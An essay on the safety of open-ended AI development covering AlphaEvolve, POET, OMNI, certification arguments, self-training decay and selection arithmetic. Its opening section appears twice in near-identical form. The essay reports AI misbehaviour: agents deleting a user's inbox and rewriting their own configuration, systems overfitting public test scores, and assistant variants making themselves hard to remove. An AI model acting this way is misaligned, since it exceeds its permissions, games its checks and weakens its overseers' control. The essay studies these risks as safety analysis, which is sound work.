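# Safety priorities if open-ended methods become a main route to AI capability

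## What open-ended AI development is and how far it has come

Open-ended AI development means building AI through a process that keeps generating variants, testing them and making new variants from the ones it has kept, with no fixed end point. The usual model is biological evolution, and another is human technology, where each invention makes others possible. The programs, agents, tasks, designs or other things such a process produces are called artifacts. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls a system open-ended if its artifacts continue to be new to an observer who can still learn from them.

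Developers built most of today's AI by picking an objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and adjusting one model until it did well on that objective. Open-ended methods may or may not become another main source of capability, but developers already use some of their techniques in production.

### One turn of the loop

A good small example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate it with a short program that trains an image classifier. An engineer marks the parts of the program that may change and writes a function that runs the program and returns its scores. The system keeps an archive, which is a store of past variants together with their scores. In the example the archive already holds an early network that labels 79.6% of images correctly and a later one, with three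 standard units called residual blocks, that labels 86.2% correctly. One turn then goes like this:

1. A controller program draws a parent from the archive, here the 86.2% version, and takes the older one along as inspiration.
2. It puts both programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The language model returns an edit, which replaces the three residual blocks with six and swaps the training algorithm for a variant that discourages large weights.
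4. The controller applies the edit, which gives a child program, and runs the engineer's scoring function on the child.
5. The child goes into the archive with its score, and the controller draws again.

The selection criterion is the test that decides which variants the process keeps and copies. A variant's lineage is its chain of ancestors and edits. AlphaEvolve found a better way to multiply matrices with a program produced by 15 successive edits.

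Older programs are worth keeping because the current best program is not always the best parent for new ones. POET, a 2019 system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, evolved a population of simulated agents along with the terrains they trained on, and occasionally moved an agent onto another agent's terrain. Some agents mastered terrains on which direct training had failed. AlphaEvolve's archive serves the same purpose. Novikov and colleagues tested this by switching the archive off, so that the language model received the same starting program every time. Results were worse on both problems they tried, averaged over three runs for each.

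Training a single model against a fixed objective uses one set of numerical weights and one loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step, an algorithm computes which small change in every weight would lower the loss, then overwrites the old weights with the new ones. The archive loop doesn't need this calculation. It can use any change whose result a program can score, including a rewrite of the training algorithm itself. It also keeps earlier versions, so a branch that once looked unpromising can still supply a parent for new ones.

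The loop alone does not make a process open-ended. In the classifier example, a person wrote a fixed test, so the search ends once no edit raises the score. Even systems that vary their own tasks can stop making progress. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can handle every terrain that its terrain generator can express. They make a similar point about AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

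### From AI-generating algorithms to language models

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) is the standard statement of the ambition to automate all of AI design. It compares two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow combine them. Clune doubted the combining step most, because the largest efforts he knew of had joined about six to thirteen blocks and he thought dozens or hundreds might be necessary. On the other route, an AI-generating algorithm produces capable AI by itself. It would need to search over neural network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which its agents train. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest of these tasks and the least studied.

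Clune gave two main reasons for taking the idea seriously. The first is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision went from hand-coded rules to hand-made features with a learned classifier, and then, from about 2012, to systems that learn the features too. The second is that evolution, starting from a simple process, has already produced the human mind. Neither reason is strong evidence about timing. The learned components were parts of systems that people still designed, and evolution, as Clune wrote, needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thought the automated route was more likely than not to succeed first, but was highly uncertain.

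Clune had in mind a process that starts from scratch. Researchers have since added a language model to the loop. The model starts with a great deal of human knowledge, and adding it changed two of the loop's steps.

The first change is the source of variants. Older evolutionary programming relied on handwritten mutation rules, which are hard to write well for any real domain. A language model can instead propose edits that make sense as code, such as the six-block edit. The quality of the model matters a good deal. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small models, needed millions of samples and evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, needs only thousands of samples and evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines. It did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to one small model.

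The second change was to have language models judge which tasks are interesting. An agent in a rich environment can always find something more to learn, but most of it is pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested a solution in a simplified version of Minecraft, mixing 15 useful tasks with 90 trivial repeats, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. A training schedule that follows learning progress alone avoids the impossible tasks but wastes time on the repeats. So the researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a list of what the agent could already do and had it sort the remaining tasks into interesting and boring. They then cut a boring task's chance of selection to a thousandth. Agents trained on this schedule beat agents trained on random tasks or on learning progress alone. The result is small,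 and the test was an easy one because the experimenters had decided beforehand which 15 tasks counted as interesting. But the method addressed a problem that hand-written formulas for novelty had repeatedly failed to solve.

Given both changes, Hughes and colleagues went further than Clune and claimed that open-endedness is necessary for artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system would have to make discoveries, and that a system that keeps making discoveries people can learn from is open-ended by definition. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned the data will eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

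I think the first half of this argument is close to true by definition, which is also its weakness. It describes what a finished superhuman system would be like, but doesn't show that anyone will build one with archives and evolving tasks.

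## What open-ended AI development is and how far it has come

Open-ended AI development means building AI through a process that keeps generating variants, testing them and making new variants from the ones it has kept, with no fixed end point. The usual model is biological evolution, and another is human technology, where each invention makes others possible. The programs, agents, tasks or designs that such a process produces are called artifacts. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls a process open-ended if its artifacts keep being new to an observer who can still learn from them.

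Developers built most of today's AI without open-ended methods, by picking an objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and adjusting one model until it did well. It is unsettled whether open-ended methods will become another main source of capability, but developers already use some of the techniques involved in production systems.

### One turn of the loop

A good small example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate it with a short program that trains an image classifier. An engineer marks the parts of the program that may change and writes a function that runs the program and returns its scores. The system keeps an archive, which is a store of past variants together with their scores. In the example the archive already holds an early network that labels 79.6% of images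 correctly and a later one, with three standard units called residual blocks, that labels 86.2% correctly. One turn then goes like this:

1. A controller program draws a parent from the archive, here the 86.2% version, and takes the older one along as inspiration.
2. It puts both programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The language model returns an edit, which replaces the three residual blocks with six and swaps the training algorithm for a variant that discourages large weights.
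4. The controller applies the edit, which gives a child program, and runs the engineer's scoring function on the child.
5. The child goes into the archive with its score, and the controller draws again.

The selection criterion is the test that decides which variants the process keeps and copies. A variant's lineage is the chain of ancestors and edits behind it. AlphaEvolve's search took 15 edits to find a better way to multiply matrices.

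Older programs are worth keeping because today's best program is not always the best one to build on. POET, a 2019 system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, evolved simulated agents along with the terrains they trained on, and occasionally moved an agent onto another agent's terrain. Some agents ended up mastering terrains that direct training could not solve. AlphaEvolve's archive serves the same purpose. When Novikov and colleagues turned it off, so that the language model received the same starting program every time, results averaged over three runs were worse on both problems they tried.

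Training a single model against a fixed objective uses one set of numerical weights and one loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step, an algorithm computes which small change to every weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and overwrites the old weights. The archive loop doesn't need this calculation. It can try any change, including a rewrite of the training algorithm itself, as long as a program can score the result. Because it keeps earlier versions, a branch that once looked unpromising can still supply a parent.

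But the loop alone does not make a process open-ended. In the classifier example, a person wrote the test and the test never changes, so the search ends once no edit raises the score. Systems that vary their own tasks can also stop producing new abilities. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can handle every terrain its generator can express. They make a similar point about AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

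### From AI-generating algorithms to language models

The goal of automating all of AI design predates these systems' success. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) compares two routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow combine them. Clune most doubted the combining step, because the notable efforts he knew of had combined around six to thirteen blocks and he thought dozens or hundreds might be necessary. The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, which produces capable AI by itself. It would have to search over neural network architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which its agents train. Clune thought generating environments was the hardest and least studied part.

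Clune had two main reasons for taking the idea seriously. One is that learned components have kept replacing hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision moved from hand-coded rules to hand-made features with a learned classifier, and then, from about 2012, to systems that learn both the features and the classifier. The other is that evolution, a simple process, has already produced the human mind. Neither reason is strong evidence about timing. The learned components were mostly parts of systems that people still designed, and evolution needed, in Clune's words, "unfathomable amounts of computation". He thought the automated route was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

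Clune imagined a process that starts from scratch. The loop now includes a language model, which starts with a great deal of human knowledge.

Older evolutionary programming created variants with handwritten mutation rules, which are hard to write well. A language model can instead propose an edit that makes sense as code, as the six-block edit does. The quality of the model matters a good deal. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small models, needed millions of samples and evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, needs only thousands of samples and evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines. It did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to one small model.

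Methods for judging which tasks are worth learning also changed. An agent in a rich environment can always find something more to learn, but most of it is pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested a way around this in a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The researchers hid 15 useful tasks among 90 trivial repeats (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. A training schedule that follows learning progress alone can avoid the impossible tasks but still spend time on the repeats. So the researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a list of what the agent could already do and had it predict which other tasks people would find interesting. They then multiplied the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001. Agents trained on this schedule beat agents trained on random tasks or on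 learning progress alone. The test favored the method, since the researchers had decided beforehand which 15 tasks counted as interesting. Still, the method made progress on a problem that hand-written formulas for novelty had repeatedly failed to solve.

Hughes and colleagues put the two changes together and argued that open-endedness is necessary for artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. This is a stronger claim than Clune's. They argue that such a system would have to make discoveries, and that a system that keeps making discoveries people can learn from is open-ended by definition. A model that learned from a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who has also learned the data will eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

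This claim is close to true by definition, but it only describes what a finished superhuman system would be like, not how anyone would build one. For that, Hughes and colleagues need a further premise, that nobody could efficiently collect in advance a dataset from which a model would learn to discover, because people seldom record the process of discovery completely. That forecast is plausible, though they consider collecting such a dataset unlikely rather than impossible.

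### Where these methods run now

AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case in practical use. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Google then used it to find a better rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications in the code that trains its Gemini models. The new rule made an important piece of that code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with the months engineers had needed. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so they in effect helped to shorten the training of their successors.

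A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. The payments firm Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced the system's general release to cloud customers.

These figures come from a company describing its own product, and even if accurate, they support only modest conclusions. A 1% saving lets Google train about 1% more for the same money, and the gain compounds only if the next search finds another saving. Google DeepMind does not report what share of its AI research uses such searches.

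The method has spread well beyond Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and its developers report strong results for the cost with language models that anyone can download. Any risks the loop carries are therefore not confined to a few laboratories. Other researchers have filled the archive with agents instead of ordinary programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, as does its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents rewrite their own code.

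AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system published in *Science* on 8 October 2026, searches for mathematical proofs. It applies a much stricter test than earlier systems by checking its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step. It solved 9 of 353 problems in one set and 44 of 492 open conjectures in another, according to EFE's *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026). Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* adds that evolutionary algorithms coordinate the system's agents, though Perlavisión is a Cuban broadcaster and a weak source for a technical claim.

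*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) applied a similar method to quantum computing. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), several independent teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem. Ideas entered a shared notebook only after Lean had verified them, and every four hours agents from each team compared proposals. By Google's own figures, the resources needed for one circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8. This is recognisably the same loop, with the notebook as the archive and Lean as the scoring function, but the teams are larger and the test is much harder to cheat.

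### How much of it is open-ended

People chose the problem and set the test in every one of these Google projects. Novikov and colleagues write that humans define the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months revising their goals and scoring rules before the system gave them valid solutions.

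The search's own contribution is also more ordinary than its name suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. A language model classified every edit, and its labels agreed well with a blind human check. The most common edit was tuning, which changes a program's numerical settings but not its structure. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise the score. When an ordinary optimizer adjusted the settings of programs taken from the middle of the mathematical runs, with 24 trials each, it equalled or beat the best program from the full evolutionary run in 13 of 15 comparisons.

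Those runs lasted only 100 iterations, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples. A stronger model or a longer search might produce more inventions. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every benchmark gain from an "evolving" system as a discovery.

Three different things are called AI doing AI research. The first is an agent that writes code on request. This is ordinary engineering, however much of a laboratory's code the agent writes, because there is no population and no selection among lineages. The second is a system such as AlphaEvolve, which has both but works toward a target set by a person and stops there. The third is a fully open-ended process, which would also keep inventing its own tasks and tests. Google's production work is of the second kind. None of the systems above has produced a leading AI model by open-ended search, so open-ended methods are not yet a main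 route to AI capability, although much of the technology is now in daily use.

### Three safety worries

The products of an open-ended system are hard to predict. If observers could foresee all of them, the system would not count as open-ended, so Hughes and colleagues call such systems unpredictable by design. Simple code search is already unpredictable to a lesser degree. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had set a new record and repeated the exact prompt behind each one ten times. They almost never got the same program back, though the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. Such unpredictability does little harm when a mathematical check can confirm that the output is right, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a new agent is safe.

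Lineages are hard to audit, though less so at present than this might suggest. AlphaEvolve produces readable code, and Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning for one scheduling problem partly because engineers could inspect and debug the result. The winning lineages that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded were also short, typically four to six steps. But they found that about 30% of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. A reviewer who sees a faulty line disappear therefore cannot assume that it won't return. Lineages would be much harder to audit if they were longer and changed a model's weights instead of its code. Clune himself expected an AI-generating algorithm to yield "a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand".

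The remaining worry is emergent fitness, which is success at being kept and copied that comes from a system's surroundings and not from a goal a designer set. Suppose a company releases many variants of an assistant and continues developing the ones customers keep. A variant that makes itself hard to remove will then do well, although nobody asked for that trait. The designer has no written test to repair in this case, as there would be if a variant had exploited a flaw in one. Pelleriti and colleagues found that kind of exploitation in two of the four systems they studied, which overfitted the public scores on at least 30% of their programming problems. AlphaEvolve leaves little room for emergent fitness because a controller does all the copying and follows scores that people defined. There is more room for it when the process has more influence over its own selection. Hyperagents kept the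 rule for choosing parents fixed in its main experiments, but also reports preliminary trials in which the system could improve that rule.

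## The argument that open-ended systems cannot be certified in advance

Certifying a system in advance means testing it now and concluding that its later behavior will be safe. Developers do roughly this with an ordinary model, because they release the same weights they test. An open-ended system keeps producing things that did not exist when it was tested, so some researchers conclude that an advance certificate provides little assurance. The most developed version of their argument starts from the formal definition of open-endedness.

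### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on. The observer, a person or a program, uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer's model after t artifacts predicts artifact T, and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable.

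It is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer predicts even worse.

It is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who has watched for longer predicts any given future artifact better.

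A television showing random static fails the novelty test. Once the observer learns that every pixel is random, no frame is harder to predict than the one before. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of static, every switch is a surprise, but it fails the learnability test because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next. Papers from a good research laboratory can pass both tests for a student in the same field, since some later paper will always be more surprising and reading the earlier ones always helps the student predict later ones.

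Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse learns nothing from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers where safety is at stake.

Some uninteresting systems meet the letter of the definition of an open-ended system. One example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step, depending on a coin toss. An observer who stops watching at step 100 can do no better than guess that the number will stay where it was. The average squared error of that guess is 10 at step 110 and 100 at step 200, and it keeps growing, so the number is novel. An observer who watches until step 190 has an average squared error of only 10 at step 200, so the number is also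 learnable.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, similarly argue that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent improves at anything. They propose to count only information that helps an agent earn more reward. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. For each level of reward, they define the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A choice among ten slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best one takes very little information. An endless row of switches is open-ended if most of them give negative rewards and a minority give positive ones, because there is always another switch to test.

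This definition is closer to what worries people about open-ended AI, since it ties the term to growing ability. But Zhu and Van Roy have worked it out only for bandits, and in one of their open-ended examples rewards can never exceed 1, so even under their definition a process can be open-ended without having ever larger effects.

### From unpredictable to uncertifiable

The certification argument comes from *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper first posted in 2025 and published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A safety team that signs off a system on a particular day knows only what it has learned by then. By the novelty condition, there will always be later artifacts to which the team gave a lower probability than it gave to earlier ones. So the team cannot foresee which later artifacts will be dangerous, and its sign-off need not hold for them. The paper's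 example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, some harmless and others useful for making dangerous biological agents.

They also define the failure formally. In the notation above, let R(t, T) be the harm that the observer at time t expects from artifact T, and let ε be the maximum acceptable harm. Certification fails if there are times t < T < T′ with R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε.

The largest gap in this argument is that a system can be hard to predict without being harmful. The novelty condition concerns only the observer's prediction error and does not imply that harm rises. The drifting number satisfies it forever and harms no one. AlphaGo, the Go program that Hughes and colleagues use as an example, kept finding moves that professionals thought improbable, but it could only place stones on a board. Conversely, a script that deletes a folder every night is highly predictable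 and can do plenty of damage.

Sheth and colleagues concede part of this. They write that their restated failure condition for alignment with human values is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". The same is true of their condition on harm, because harm is not part of the definition of open-endedness.

The failure condition is therefore an added assumption, and systems that are not open-ended can satisfy it too. Suppose a machine repeats the same ten outputs forever, and only the last of them is harmful. An observer who knows the cycle expects little harm from output nine and a lot from output ten, which is enough to satisfy the formula. One of the paper's real cases also has little to do with novelty. An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, had an instruction to ask its user before acting on the user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program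 compressed it and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. This was a serious failure, but it came from limited memory, which many systems with fixed goals also have.

Another problem with the formula is that both risk estimates come from the same observer at the same moment. If R(t, T′) is above ε, the observer at time t already expects the later artifact to be dangerous, and a competent safety team would refuse to certify. The team should worry about an artifact that looks safe at time t, so that R(t, T′) ≤ ε, but whose true expected harm is above ε, because certification would then fail. Whether this happens depends on the particular system and does not follow from novelty.

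The step from loss to probability also fails, though less seriously. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss on an artifact goes with a higher predicted probability, which is true of the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. They then conclude that a higher average loss means a lower average probability, which does not follow. Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and gives another a probability of 0.9 in 60% of cases and 0.01 in the other 40%. The second artifact's average loss is 1.9, nearly three times as high, but its average probability is also higher, at 0.54. The logarithm makes the loss from confident mistakes so large that it dominates the average.

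The argument is easy to repair, because the average logarithm of the probability does fall and the remaining steps can use that instead. The correction should not reassure a safety team. An artifact that usually matches the team's expectations, and is otherwise something the team had almost ruled out, is arguably harder to certify than one that is always as unpredictable as a coin flip.

### What testing again can do

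Sheth and colleagues base their conclusion on the novelty condition, but the learnability condition matters just as much for safety testing. It guarantees that an observer who keeps watching predicts every future artifact better than one who stopped. So although a certificate becomes outdated under this definition, renewing it with new observations improves it. For example, a team that can tolerate an average squared error of 10 on the drifting number needs to look again only every ten steps.

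This is a reason to test repeatedly, and Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation. A second OpenClaw incident they cite shows why the interval between tests matters. According to a web post, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. The initial sign-off did not help, but comparing the file each day with the previous day's version would have.

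The definition does not settle how much repeated testing helps, because learnability does not limit the error of an observer who has seen every artifact so far. If the drifting number's steps grow so that the average squared size of step k is k, the number is still novel and learnable. But after step 10, even an observer who looks before every step has an average squared error above 10. If a real system's artifacts change like this, a team could test before every release and still predict the next artifact poorly.

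Observers also learn only about what they measure. For Hughes and colleagues, the loss represents whatever the observer considers worth learning. A team that tracks an agent's programming skill may learn nothing about its willingness to deceive. Even close study can miss weaknesses. Researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Hughes and colleagues cite this to show that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system has covered the whole problem.

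The most serious limit is that people can fall behind. An average Go player eventually learns nothing from the games of a superhuman program, because its style is too strange. Hughes and colleagues point out that people who no longer understand what a system produces cannot oversee it properly, and that the system then stops being open-ended for them. Every open-ended system is learnable by definition, but only for as long as its observers keep up. The definition therefore gives no assurance about a system they can no longer understand, which is the kind a safety team has most reason to fear.

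A certificate can rest on a check that every artifact must pass, or on a limit to what any artifact can do, instead of on prediction. Nobody can predict which proof AlphaProof Nexus will find, but Lean rejects the proof if it is wrong. The rules of Go limit what AlphaGo can do. The certification argument does not rule out either kind of certificate. It is strongest for agents that act in the world, where no program can reliably check for harm and the limits are loose. Sheth and colleagues say that agents built on language models are their main concern, and for those the argument is a fair warning, even though the formal version does not prove its conclusion.

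### An attempt to prove that safety decays

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing reason why safety should get worse over time. They claim that a group of language-model agents that trains on its own output cannot simultaneously keep evolving, remain completely isolated from human input and stay as safe as it was at the start.

One mathematical model represents human safety standards as an ideal probability distribution over texts, and measures the safety of a group of AI agents by how far their distribution is from it. In each round the agents generate N texts and train on nothing else. A kind of safe response that the agents give with probability p will be missing from a round with probability (1 − p)^N. If N is 1,000, a response with a probability of 1% is almost never missing, while one with a probability of 0.1% is missing from about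 37% of rounds. Training then does nothing to maintain the missing response, so it becomes rarer and is missing more often. Over many rounds the agents lose the rare parts of safe behavior.

The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on an assumption about forgetting. Wang and colleagues assume that when the data contain neither a response nor anything close to it, the response's probability shrinks by a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. How often the data have such a gap depends on what counts as close. Neural networks generalize, so practice at refusing one kind of dangerous request may well preserve the refusal of another.

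Wang and colleagues also use a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, to show that an isolated system cannot gain information about the ideal distribution, but this does not show that the system must lose any. Their measure of safety would also record a collapse if the agents ended up giving the same harmless answer to every question, because the agents' distribution would then be very far from the ideal one.

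So the title's claim that safety is "always vanishing" goes beyond the proof, which shows that isolated systems typically degrade if their training reaches a stage at which parts of safe behavior have become very rare. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the result as "a design constraint rather than a universal empirical law", which seems right. Complete isolation is one of the premises, so whoever runs a self-training system can avoid the conclusion by continuing to bring in outside information about safety, for example through repeated human evaluation.

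### Three levels of incentives

Whether a designer can steer an open-ended system toward safe results is a separate question from whether an observer can foresee what it will do. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution had no designer, so they analyze it as if someone had wanted it to produce beneficial general intelligence.

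| Level | Meaning | Training an image classifier | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including safety | A classifier that labels images well | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | The pressure that actually drives the search | Raise accuracy | Survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn | None | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

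The gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives arises when the designer chooses the rule. In directed search, which optimizes for a stated goal, the designer can turn the objective into incentives almost directly, for example by rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. Even so, the reward can be flawed. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it collects and learns to puncture its own bag so it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. The designer can at least see the fault in that reward and rewrite it.

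Survival and reproduction have no obvious connection to intelligence. Many lineages have survived and reproduced for billions of years without becoming intelligent, though one led to people. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the explicit incentive in open-ended search is often a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will eventually produce what the designer wants. A designer who guesses wrong finds out only after a long run, and may not know which part of the incentive to change.

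Agents can develop incentives that differ from the explicit incentives that shaped them. Evolution gave people drives that led to survival and reproduction in their ancestors' environment, not a desire to maximize their number of descendants. Hunger made people eat when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. This gap is hard to detect in advance because an agent that pursues a drive behaves like one that pursues the outcome the drive once served until the environment changes, so a safety test in the old environment would find nothing wrong.

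The designer therefore steers indirectly at two steps. The conditions they set up favor some agents over others, and those agents act on drives that nobody chose. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or an organization that allocates research funds. AlphaEvolve is much closer to directed search because it uses a hand-written scoring function, and the programs it usually evolves have no drives.

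Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, such as justice, love and intellectual work, exists because people escaped the evolutionary pressure to reproduce as much as possible. A designer might therefore want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Much AI safety research instead tries to tie an AI's goals closely to human wishes, because a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm.

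Evolution is weak support for letting agents outgrow their incentives. Its outcome counts as a success only if we choose beneficial intelligence as the objective after seeing the result. Had the objective been to spread genes, contraception would be a plain case of misalignment. The people who judge the outcome to be good are also products of the search. A designer who ran such a process would get agents with goals that the process never set, and nothing in the process would make those goals good. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to have a solution and say they offer few confident recommendations. They note that people have bred wolves into friendly dogs, but also that the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

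### Speed, novelty and safety

Ecoffet and colleagues treat how best to balance creativity and control as an open question. They imagine one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency decides what they study and what they may share. The first society makes more discoveries, including some that would be better left unpublished.

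Sheth and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the trade-off between speed (how quickly a system generates artifacts), novelty (how original the artifacts are) and safety (how well the system keeps to constraints and avoids harm). They write that "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural but give no proof, and their definitions are too loose to support one. For example, they offer no scale for originality.

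Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry of add-on skills grew past 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This single case, with no comparison, does not show that slower growth would have produced fewer vulnerabilities per skill, or that the more original skills were less safe. Vulnerable add-ons are also a familiar problem in software registries that are not open-ended.

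It is easy to defend the weaker claim that, with a fixed amount of review, speed and novelty reduce safety. Suppose a review team has 100 hours a week, and checking an artifact takes one hour if it is of a familiar kind and ten hours if it is very unusual. If the system produces 50 very unusual artifacts a week, the team can check only ten, and the other 40 go out unchecked. Producing artifacts faster, or making them stranger, increases the number left unchecked.

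But the amount of review is not fixed. Lean can check a strange proof without a mathematician reading it, so a system that uses it can become faster and more original without accepting more invalid proofs. Any system short of the best possible design can also improve in speed, originality and safety at once. The word "necessarily" is therefore too strong, because the trade-off depends on how good the available checks are.

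Sheth and colleagues want designers to state what balance they have chosen between creativity and safety, with more freedom in art and games and more caution in fields such as drug discovery. They oppose limiting creativity until researchers fully understand safety.

Safety can also be a constraint on the other two. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that continue to change after deployment, defines safe self-evolution this way, requiring every update to stay within a permitted region. Researchers could then count rejected updates to measure how much safety restricts the system. The survey also proposes measuring how fast a system adapts and how often its safety gets worse, which are roughly the quantities needed to test the triangle. However, it finds that there is still no standard way to evaluate systems that change continuously.

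## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Selection could push an unpredictable process toward harm, because a harmful trait that helps a variant get copied becomes more common whether or not anyone wants it. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how fast this could happen and how much checking would prevent it.

### How fast a harmful trait spreads

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose 1% of the variants in a population carry a harmful trait that gives them a 10% copying advantage, so that each carrier leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that another variant leaves. Copies always inherit the trait. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, it must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a 9,801-fold increase. This takes

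ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations.

The trait takes about 16 years to spread if a generation is a public release and a developer makes six releases a year, but about ten days if a generation is one round of an automated loop that runs ten rounds a day. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. By that definition, the trait takes 24 to 96 years to spread.

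The early stages are easy to miss because the carriers' share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first generation and takes 25 generations to reach 10%. It then takes another 46 generations to reach 90%.

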